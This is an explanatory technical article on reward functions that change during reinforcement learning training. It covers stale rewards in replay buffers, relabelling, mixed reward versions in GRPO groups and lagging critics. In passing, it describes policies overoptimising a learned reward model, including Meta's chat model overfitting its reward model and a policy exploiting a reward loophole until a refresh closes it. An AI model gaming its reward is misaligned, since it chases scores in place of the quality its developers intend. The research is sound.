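# Engineering failures caused by reward functions that change during reinforcement learning training

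## How a reward function can change during training

In reinforcement learning, a program such as a game player, robot controller or language model learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, which can be a rule, program or model, gives each action or response a numerical score. Standard methods assume that this function stays the same throughout training, but in working systems it often changes. Engineers retrain it on newer data, rewrite its rubrics, or change the weights of its terms during a run. Parts of the training system that still rely on the old scores can then update the program in the wrong direction.

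### The reinforcement learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy, the part that learns, gives the probability of each action at each temperature and starts out random. After each action, the thermostat reads the new temperature and receives its reward, and the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely.

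A heater takes time to warm a room, so the reward for switching it on arrives late. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of all later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the current policy, and many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it. From the critic comes the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected:

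$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state. Training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The policy learns only from the advantage, so an error in V does as much harm as an error of the same size in r.

For a language model, the critic is usually another large network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a group baseline, which is the average score of several responses sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts this baseline from each response's score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

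Algorithms also differ in how old their training data can be. On-policy methods, such as GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learn from what the policy has just produced and discard each batch after a few updates. Off-policy methods also reuse older experience, often from a replay buffer that holds past states, actions and rewards. Large language model training is often only approximately on-policy. Many systems generate text and update the policy at the same time on separate machines, so a response may come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

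### Reward models and human feedback

Nobody can write a program that measures how helpful a reply is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs instead, and engineers train a network, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long. With language models, annotators compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to one prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula links their choices to scores:

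$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, annotators should prefer it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess. Fitting the model means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)) over all comparisons, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary because the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the fit equally good.

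The policy then trains against the reward model, usually with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy (as a rule, the model as it stood before this stage):

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

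The KL penalty is used because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. If training pushes the reward model's score too far, true quality stops improving or falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and training the policy against a smaller copy of it. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined past some point. In that experiment, adding a KL penalty limited the divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

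### A reward with a version number

In the standard setting, Lambert writes, researchers treat the reward as a static part of the environment. The function r(s,a) has no time index, so the same action in the same state always earns the same expected score. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) explains that any given policy then has one constant level of performance, J(π). Because of this, a rising learning curve means that the policy has improved.

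With a non-stationary reward, r(s,a) becomes r_k(s,a), where k is the version in force. Every quantity defined from the reward then also depends on k, including the value function V_k. An unchanged policy can score J₁(π) = 0.6 under the first version and J₂(π) = 0.4 under the second, and each version has its own best policy. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) therefore evaluates a learner by dynamic regret, its shortfall against the best policy for each episode's reward.

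A reward function can change version while its network weights stay the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts rubrics, judge prompts, thresholds, aggregation rules and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function and recommends versioning them together with the model. By that standard, rewording a judge's prompt halfway through a run creates a new version of the reward function.

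Engineers sometimes schedule changes to the reward function before training begins, so every later version is known in advance. This schedule is called a reward curriculum. For example, a thermostat controller might get a reward of 1 for any temperature within 10°F of the target during the first thousand episodes, and only for temperatures within 2°F after that. A temperature 5°F from the target would then receive 1 early in training and 0 later.

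When a reward model is retrained on new data, engineers can't know in advance how the reward will change. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's production system for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which went through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle, the team deployed a model, gathered conversations and annotations, trained reward models on them and used these to train the next chat model. Christiano and colleagues kept training their reward model on new comparisons while the policy was training, and they warn that the reward may be non-stationary as a result.

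A reward can also move with nobody editing it, if its formula contains the current policy. Many PPO implementations subtract the KL penalty from the reward itself, so that a response earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing a response y and the reference model's. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the penalty is zero. Once the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference to write y, the penalty lowers the reward for that same response by 0.46 at β = 0.1. Early implementations also adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, though Lambert reports that most current ones keep β constant. Standard GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so the penalty doesn't change the reward.

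In theory, adding whatever changes (here, the version number) to the state makes any of these problems stationary again. This is practical for a planned schedule but helps little with a retrained reward model, because the next version does not exist yet and the critic has no data from which to learn that version's rewards.

### What a new version does to the scores

Theorists often measure change with a variation budget. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward part of this budget as the sum, over consecutive episodes, of the largest change in reward for any state and action. This measure is convenient for proofs but too coarse for debugging, because adding five points to every reward can use as much of the budget as reversing the ranking. An engineer needs to know whether a change has shifted the scale or zero point, reranked the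 same outputs, or altered the reward function's behaviour on outputs that no earlier version had scored.

We can distinguish them with an invented example that has four responses to one prompt. The policy already writes A, B and C but has never written D.

| Reward version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New zero point | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| New ranking | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
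| New behaviour on D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Under the original reward function, responses A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, so their group advantages are −1, 0 and +1 before any division by the standard deviation. Adding 5 to every score raises the average to 7 but leaves these advantages unchanged. With a critic that still predicts 2, however, the advantages would be +4, +5 and +6, and the update would reinforce all three responses, including the worst. Doubling every original score doubles the group advantages before normalisation, and in the KL-penalised objective it favours the same policy as halving β.

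Under the new ranking, B has the highest advantage, so training begins to undo the policy's earlier preference for C. This is often the purpose of the change, for instance when annotators have decided that C was flattery.

The change in the last row is the hardest to notice. While the policy writes only A, B and C, the two versions agree on every score and every update, and a test on stored responses would show no difference. When the policy happens to write D, the new version gives it an advantage of +3 in a group of all four, where the original would have given it −1.5, and the policy moves towards D.

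How often a run reaches such unscored cases depends on two gaps, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats separately. The training prompts may differ from those that annotators saw, and the policy's responses may differ from those that annotators compared. Only the response gap depends on the policy's parameters, so it can widen during training even if the prompts never change. In practice, refreshing a reward model can produce all three effects at once.

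### Ordinary data shift under a fixed reward

Reinforcement learning is never fully stationary, even with a fixed reward function. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes three things that still change. The training data change because the policy visits new states as it improves. The true value function changes because V(s) is the return under the current policy. The critic's target changes because it includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, which shifts with every update.

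Changes in the states visited or in the policy that collects the data do not alter what the learner ought to do. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates them from changes in the reward or in the environment's dynamics, which can alter the optimal Q-function, the best return obtainable after taking a given action in a given state. Engineers can check whether the reward has changed by freezing a batch of outputs and scoring it again later with the same scorer settings. If only the data has shifted, the scores will match, apart from any randomness in the scorer.

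Existing methods cope with ordinary shift partly because old rewards, such as those stored in a replay buffer, stay correct. Once the reward function changes, those rewards are out of date unless someone recomputes them, which is called relabelling. A new reward function can also move the critic's target in every state at once, whereas small policy updates tend to move it gradually.

Even temporary changes during training can have lasting effects on a network. Igl and colleagues trained an image classifier for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data). In one variant, they started with all the labels wrong and gradually corrected them over the first 1,000 epochs. After the remaining 1,500 epochs on clean data, accuracy on the training images had almost fully recovered, but accuracy on unseen images stayed clearly lower. The experiment involved no reward function, so it gives only weak reason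 to suspect that early training on a faulty reward could do similar lasting damage.

### Why teams change the reward at all

Given these costs, freezing the reward model looks attractive. The trouble is that its accuracy depends on what the policy writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the argument precise. Let θ° be the reward model parameters that best fit human preferences on the starting policy's responses, and θ* those that fit best on the responses of the policy after i updates. With L_i as the prediction loss on these later responses,

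$$L_i(\theta^\circ) \ge L_i(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are equal at the start, when the policies are identical, and generally differ afterwards. More comparisons of the starting policy's responses do not remove the difference, because θ° is already the best fit that unlimited data of that kind could give. The argument applies only if the reward model cannot represent human judgment exactly, which is a safe assumption for a network that imitates people.

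Returns also diminish quickly when data is limited. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the divergence worth allowing but raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The law closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, but these experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than running reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that experimenters pick the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. Comparing the outputs of a partly trained policy breaks that assumption, so the limit may not hold for a team that keeps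 collecting comparisons.

The twelfth version of Meta's production chat model beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user-traffic prompts according to the reward model, compared with 50–65% for successful releases, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting to the reward model and have since aimed to keep win rates under that model below 65%. The team also changed its annotation questions for reasons unrelated to drift, such as the arrival of image generation and newly discovered failures.

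A frozen reward does not always become less reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model scored a small language model's answers for 100 training steps, and its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. But the run was short, and in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left the policy little signal to exploit.

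To correct for drift, the reward model would ideally be refitted after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that this would take too much computation, so they refit it only after a fixed number of updates. Between refits, the reward model stays fixed while the policy drifts away from the data the model was fitted to, and the scores can jump at each refit.

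## Stored experience scored by an earlier reward

An off-policy algorithm's replay buffer stores the reward for each action as a number. When engineers update the reward model, the rewards already in the buffer still come from the earlier version. Buffer entries usually don't record which version produced the reward, and the algorithm treats old and new rewards alike.

### How an old reward reaches the policy

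Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm common in simulated robotics. Its critic predicts Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. The reward model scores the action, and the buffer stores the entry (s, a, s′, r).
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of entries from the buffer and computes a Bellman target for each, y = r + γV̄(s′). Here V̄(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, which comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic.
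3. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(s,a) − y)².
4. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with a higher Q.

The old reward enters at step 2, because r is the stored number. The policy never uses r directly, but it follows Q, which the critic learned from targets that contain r.

Suppose the buffer holds one state-action pair 100,000 times. In 90,000 of these entries the reward is 0, from the old version, and in the other 10,000 it is 1, from the new version. Leaving aside the value of the next state, the critic looks for the prediction q that minimises

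$$90{,}000\,q^2 + 10{,}000\,(q-1)^2$$

The minimum is at q = 0.1, a reward that neither version gave. If another action in the same state earns 0.3 under both versions, the policy will prefer that action, although the new reward function scores it far lower. The error also accumulates over time. If the action leads back to the same state and γ is 0.99, the critic settles on a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, when the correct return is 100.

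New entries dilute the old ones only if the policy keeps taking the action. The estimate reaches 0.5 after another 80,000 entries with the new reward, but a policy that has learned to avoid the action will collect few of them, so the critic can keep underrating the action until the old entries drop out of the buffer. An overestimate is easier to correct. If a refresh closes a loophole and lowers the reward from 1 to 0, the same mixture gives an estimate of 0.9. The policy goes on exploiting the loophole for a while, but each repetition adds an entry with the correct reward of 0.

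### PEBBLE and the case for relabelling

Christiano and colleagues avoided stale rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which need much more experience to learn a task than off-policy ones do. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and corrected the rewards stored in its replay buffer.

PEBBLE starts with 10,000 steps of exploration, during which the robot earns a reward for reaching states far from those already in the buffer. It then alternates between learning the reward and learning the task. On the locomotion tasks, every 20,000 steps:

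1. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the answers join a permanent dataset.
2. The algorithm trains the reward model, an ensemble of three small networks, on this dataset.
3. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every entry in the buffer.
4. SAC resumes training on the relabelled buffer and adds new entries with the current reward.

Relabelling also replaces the exploration rewards from the opening phase, so SAC can reuse that experience to learn the actual task.

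Lee and colleagues tested the effect of relabelling on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. A scripted teacher answered 1,400 queries, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Over ten runs, relabelling clearly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, without scores, and the comparison covers only one task, so it is better evidence that these methods help than of how much they help. With the same number of queries, the complete algorithm matched SAC trained on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks tested.

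In a later experiment, only part of the buffer kept outdated rewards. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, filled the buffer with 50,000 transitions from a random policy before training and gave each a reward of zero. Their method normally relabels these transitions whenever the reward model changes, and it reached an average score of 931 on Walker-walk, a task with a two-legged robot. When they kept the zero rewards for the whole run, performance was worse, though this result, too, appears only as a curve.

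The zeros were nearly correct, because a random policy earns almost no true reward on this task. By the end of a 500,000-step run, the frozen entries made up only about 9% of the collected experience. Their share was much larger early in training, which may be when they did most of the harm. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the small initial error persists without relabelling, but that relabelling can shrink it as the reward model improves. In a test on another task, they gave zeros to transitions from a fully trained policy, and the method failed. Stale entries in the buffer were not the only cause, because the reward model had also trained on those false zeros.

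### Discarding old data instead

An on-policy algorithm has no buffer to relabel. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, which learns rewards from preferences in the same way but trains the policy with PPO. The comparison used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each, and gave both methods the same exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks.

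In its appendix, *B-Pref* calls PPO "more robust" to changing rewards and SAC "not robust". The comparison did not test that claim, because PEBBLE relabels its buffer, which removes SAC's main weakness. It shows that an off-policy method with relabelling can beat an on-policy method under learned rewards. Isolating the effect of the changing reward would also require running SAC on an uncorrected buffer and both algorithms on a frozen reward model.

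In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran both methods and reported scores as fractions of the return earned by a policy trained on the true reward. With 10,000 comparisons on Button Press, a robot-arm task, PEBBLE averaged 0.66 and PrefPPO 0.18. With 500 comparisons on Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE averaged 0.56 and PrefPPO 0.80, so reusing relabelled data is not always better than discarding it.

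The harm from a stale reward also depends on how much the reward model changes at each update. Metcalf and colleagues measured this change by computing the variance of each stored transition's predicted reward across successive updates. They compared PEBBLE with their own method, REED, which also trains the reward network to predict the state that an action will lead to. This extra task uses every transition in the buffer and needs no human labels.

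On Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, REED's reward predictions were steadier than PEBBLE's when the teacher had given few comparisons. With 500 or more comparisons, the two methods differed little. REED also learned better policies from few comparisons. With 50 on Walker-walk, its two variants averaged 0.66 and 0.62, against 0.21 for PEBBLE alone. Metcalf and colleagues think steadier rewards only partly explain this improvement, since REED's reward function may also be more accurate.

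### What relabelling costs and what it leaves uncorrected

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review, names the high cost of relabelling as the main limitation of this approach. PEBBLE's own settings suggest that the cost can be small. Its Quadruped-walk run has 70 queries per session, so 1,400 queries take 20 sessions, spread over about 400,000 steps. The buffer grows by 20,000 entries between sessions, and relabelling all of it each time means scoring

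$$20{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 4.2 \text{ million entries}$$

With one update per step and a batch size of 1,024, SAC processes about 410 million entries over the same period, so relabelling adds about 1% to that total. The reward networks are also smaller than the critic, and scoring requires no gradient calculation.

Scoring becomes expensive when a large language model does it. At a tenth of a cent per judgment, the same 4.2 million scores would cost about $4,200. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) avoided this cost in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. They trained a traffic-light controller on the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano, a language model that compared descriptions of traffic at a simulated junction. A small two-layer network learned to predict those preferences and relabelled the whole buffer after every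 update, so the language model didn't have to.

Relabelling also requires every input that the reward function uses. PEBBLE needs only states and actions, which the buffer already stores. A reward based on camera images needs the images, and a judge that checks a coding agent's work may need the test output and the final state of the files. If the training system saved only the score, engineers cannot recompute it. They also cannot recompute a person's direct rating unless the person rates the behaviour again or a model learns to predict the ratings. If the reward is a weighted sum, storing each term separately lets engineers apply new weights without running the scorers again.

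Relabelling can introduce errors throughout the buffer if the new reward model was trained only on recent comparisons, because that model may score early behaviour inaccurately. PEBBLE reduces this risk by keeping every earlier comparison in the reward model's training data.

Relabelling corrects r in the Bellman target but leaves V̄(s′) unchanged, so the critic still uses estimates learned from the old rewards. Metcalf and colleagues froze the final reward function from a REED run and trained a new SAC policy on it from scratch. On Quadruped-walk with more than 200 comparisons, the new policy outperformed the one trained while the reward was changing, even though the original run had used relabelling. On Walker-walk, the new policy usually did slightly worse. The new policy had a fresh critic, but it also avoided training on the inaccurate early reward functions, so the difference on Quadruped-walk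 cannot be attributed to the critic alone.

### Mixed reward versions in language model training

Language model training with GRPO usually has no large replay buffer, but responses and their scores can still wait in a queue. Asynchronous systems generate responses and update the policy on separate machines so that, as Lambert explains, one long answer does not delay the whole batch. In such a system, a reward model or judge can change after scoring only some of the responses to a prompt.

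Suppose that four responses to one prompt are equally good, and that the old reward version would give each of them a score of 2. The new version adds 1 to every score. If the switch happens halfway through the group, GRPO receives the following scores, with an average of 2.5:

| Response | Reward version | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | Old | 2 | −0.5 |
| C | New | 3 | +0.5 |
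| D | New | 3 | +0.5 |

If either version had scored all four samples, their advantages would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Because the versions are mixed, training makes C and D more likely and A and B less likely, although all four are equally good.

Standard GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become −1 and +1. A new version that added only 0.01 would produce almost the same advantages for equally good responses, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference.

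Long responses often finish last, so the new version is more likely to score them. If it gives higher scores than the old version, it would accidentally reward length, and if it gives lower scores, it would punish length. These errors would tend to cancel out over many groups if chance decided which responses the new version scored. The effect is limited to groups in progress during a switch, so a single refresh in a long run would affect few groups, while frequent rubric updates would affect many more.

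The usual corrections for asynchronous training do not fix outdated scores, because they address changes in the policy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) explains that in fully asynchronous training, new weights can arrive in the middle of a task, so different policies may produce different parts of one trajectory. *DORA* (2026), a training system, gives each policy a version number and requires the policy that wrote a response to be at most K versions behind the current one. An importance ratio, the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, then adjusts the size of the update. Neither correction changes the stored score. In the example above, if the current policy wrote all four responses, every ratio is 1 and the false advantages are not reduced.

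The theoretical analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same assumption. It allows the policy that writes the responses to differ from the one being updated, but it uses a single reward function throughout. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others in the group from that response's reward, which would give about −0.67 and +0.67 in the example before any normalisation.

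*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous run by the company Reflection that generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If a team changed a rubric during such a run, any group of rollouts in progress at that moment could receive scores from two versions of the rubric.

A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that measured the damage from GRPO groups that mix scores from different reward versions, and no system that attaches a reward version to every score. The damage is therefore a prediction from the arithmetic of GRPO.

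The search did find a system that accepts delayed rewards. *AMARIS* (2026) scores each batch immediately with the current rubrics while a separate process works on improving them, and the improved rubrics apply only to later scoring. This leaves the rubrics "slightly off-policy", as the paper acknowledges, but training doesn't have to wait for them. If each switch falls between groups, the only drawback is that the policy learns from slightly outdated rubrics, because all the responses in a group are scored with the same version and any constant difference between versions cancels out.

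The order of operations can prevent the reward function from changing partway through a batch. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research agent with evolving rubrics, scores its rollouts before updating its store of rubrics, then sends the completed samples and rewards to the trainer. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires all trajectories in a group to share one policy snapshot and one task configuration. This rule would also keep the reward function the same within a group if the configuration included the scorer's version.

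*RAR^2* (2026) comes closest to a reward version tag. Several workers score the responses to a prompt in parallel and finish at different times. A coordinator stores their results under a prompt key and a round number, waits until the whole group has arrived or a time limit passes, and then selects the rubrics that are reliable enough to use. It saves that selection and applies it to late results, so the same rubrics apply to every response in the group.

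A general version of this safeguard would store the reward version beside the policy version and prevent a group baseline from being computed with more than one reward version. This rule has to be stricter than the K-version limit for policies because no importance ratio can convert an old score into a new one. When a group contains two reward versions, the system can drop the group or rescore all its responses with one of them. *HarnessRL* (2026) already rescores responses for another purpose. It applies the current and proposed rubrics to the same recorded group, with the policy held fixed, to separate the effect of a new rubric from that of a new policy. Rescoring a group of eight responses requires eight more judgments, which should take much less compute than generating eight long agent trajectories again.

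## Value functions that still predict the old reward

Relabelling corrects the rewards stored in a buffer, but the critic's predictions depend on its weights, which change only with further training. Until the critic has learned to predict returns under the new reward function, every advantage estimate compares new rewards with predictions learned from the old ones.

### A change that leaves every ranking alone

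Suppose a policy answers two prompts, A and B. For each prompt, it writes either a better or a worse answer with equal probability. The old reward function gives the better answer 0.5 and the worse one −0.5, so the critic correctly predicts 0 for both prompts. A new version of the reward function adds 1 to the reward for every answer to A and subtracts 1 from the reward for every answer to B.

| Answer | New reward | Advantage with the old critic | After batch normalisation | Correct advantage |
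|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.34 | +0.5 |
| A, worse | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.45 | −0.5 |
| B, better | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | +0.5 |
| B, worse | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.34 | −0.5 |

The policy cannot choose its prompts, and the new version ranks the answers exactly as the old one did, so the policy's task has not changed. But training now reinforces even the worse answer to A and discourages even the better answer to B. Normalising over the batch does not help, because the batch mean is still 0 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.12 changes no signs. Subtracting a batch mean removes the critic's error only when the error is the same on every prompt.

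Refreshing a reward model can easily shift rewards by a different amount for each prompt. Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards can have a different arbitrary zero point. Two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well can therefore differ by +1 on every answer to one prompt and −1 on every answer to another.

The critic's error shrinks as it trains on the new rewards. If each update removes 5% of the remaining error, half is left after about 14 updates and a tenth after about 45. How much the error harms the policy in the meantime depends on how the algorithm uses the critic.

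### When a stale critic only adds noise

Some algorithms compute the advantage as the full sampled return minus V(s). The critic then serves only as a baseline, and its errors cancel on average. In the example, we describe the policy on each prompt by the log-odds of writing the better answer, which start at 0. Sampling the better answer moves the log-odds by half its advantage, and sampling the worse answer moves them by minus half its advantage.

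With the old critic, sampling the better answer to A moves the log-odds by +0.75, and sampling the worse one moves them by −0.25. Both are equally likely, so the average is +0.25. On B, the better answer moves them by −0.25 and the worse one by +0.75, which gives the same average. A correct critic would give +0.25 every time. The old critic leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much noisier, and some of them go the wrong way.

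This holds for any number of answers, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Here b(s) is the baseline. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that a baseline can be any function of what happened before the action, however inaccurate, without changing the expected gradient. This holds exactly for the plain policy gradient but only approximately for PPO, because PPO takes several steps on each batch and clips updates differently for positive and negative advantages.

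An outdated baseline can also change how the policy develops, as well as adding noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline. Their gradients have the same variance, but the policies develop differently. A low baseline makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried ("committal" behaviour), while a high baseline pushes it towards other actions. For the natural policy gradient algorithm, the paper proves that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy, whereas some higher baselines guarantee an optimal one.

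*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a "committal rate" to measure how quickly a learner commits to one action. If the learner samples the same action forever and the probability of all the other actions shrinks like t^(−α), the committal rate is α. The paper cites earlier findings that a baseline reduces committal behaviour, and that this reduction may matter more than the baseline's effect on variance.

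In the two-prompt example, the stale baseline is 1 too low on A and 1 too high on B. The policy may therefore settle too early on whichever answer to A it samples first. By the same reasoning, a refresh that raises scores is riskier for exploration than one that lowers them.

### When it biases the policy

Most PPO implementations do not use full returns. They use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

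$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the sampled return minus V(s_t), so a stale critic adds no bias. At any lower λ, the critic's predictions for later states stay in the sum, which is called bootstrapping. Those predictions depend on which action the agent took, so their errors do not cancel.

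For example, suppose an agent can stop immediately for a reward of 0.5, or continue to a second state where the reward is 1 under the new reward function and was 0 under the old one. The critic still predicts 0 for the second state. Let b be its prediction for the first state, and let γ = 1. At λ = 0, the advantage of stopping is 0.5 − b and that of continuing is −b, so training favours stopping, although continuing gives twice the reward. Collecting more samples doesn't help while the critic stays the same.

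For general λ, the advantage of continuing is λ − b. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, this is correctly higher than the advantage of stopping, 0.5 − b. But if the reward of 1 arrives n steps after the choice, the advantage of continuing is λⁿ − b. With the same λ, this falls below 0.5 − b once n reaches 14, and training again favours stopping.

A language model's answer can be thousands of tokens long, with a single reward at the end. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of that reward directly. The rest of its advantage comes from differences between the critic's predictions, so a critic that still predicts the old reward will keep training early tokens towards it.

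Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, reported a training failure caused by a critic that started with wrong value estimates. Following common practice, they initialised the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The predicted value therefore rose along each answer, giving early tokens falsely positive advantages. The policy began to write shorter answers, and its score on competition mathematics fell.

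Two changes fixed this: first training the critic on full returns from a fixed policy, then keeping λ = 1 for the critic's targets while using a lower λ for the policy. Together they raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the critic started out predicting the wrong quantity, as it does just after a refresh of the reward function.

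Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a lower λ in the policy update adds no bias, whatever the value function. Their derivation removes the baseline V(s_t) but keeps the critic's predictions for later states. The result of Schulman and colleagues implies that the claim holds only if those predictions are accurate, so it can't be relied on after a reward change.

Algorithms with a learned Q-function, such as SAC, depend on the critic even more. Tang and Berseth point out in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* that an error in Q biases both the critic and the policy, because the critic's target and the policy's objective both contain Q. They studied errors that arise under a fixed reward, when an update on one batch changes the predictions for states outside it. Errors left over from an old reward affect the same target and objective. If Q still ranks actions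 by the old reward, the policy moves towards the old optimum until the critic has relearned.

### What a group baseline gives up

GRPO computes its baseline from each group's current scores, so there are no old predictions to correct. In the two-prompt example, the new group averages are 1 and −1, and all four advantages are correct in the first batch after the change.

The disadvantage is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training cannot tell which step of a long solution earned the reward. The policy must also write several answers per prompt. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, compared the two approaches on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The figures are each method's best success rate on validation tasks:

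| Task | PPO (critic) | GRPO (group baseline) | EVPO (switches between them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake, a grid world with random slips | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The critic helped most on tasks with many turns, where credit for individual steps matters. On mathematics, the two methods performed about equally. Switching to GRPO to avoid critic lag therefore sacrifices little performance on single-answer tasks but could substantially reduce it for agents.

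EVPO decides between the two baselines by measuring explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

A critic that perfectly predicts deterministic returns would have an explained variance of 1, and one that always predicts the same value has an explained variance of 0. When explained variance is zero or negative, the critic adds more variance than it removes, so EVPO uses the average return instead.

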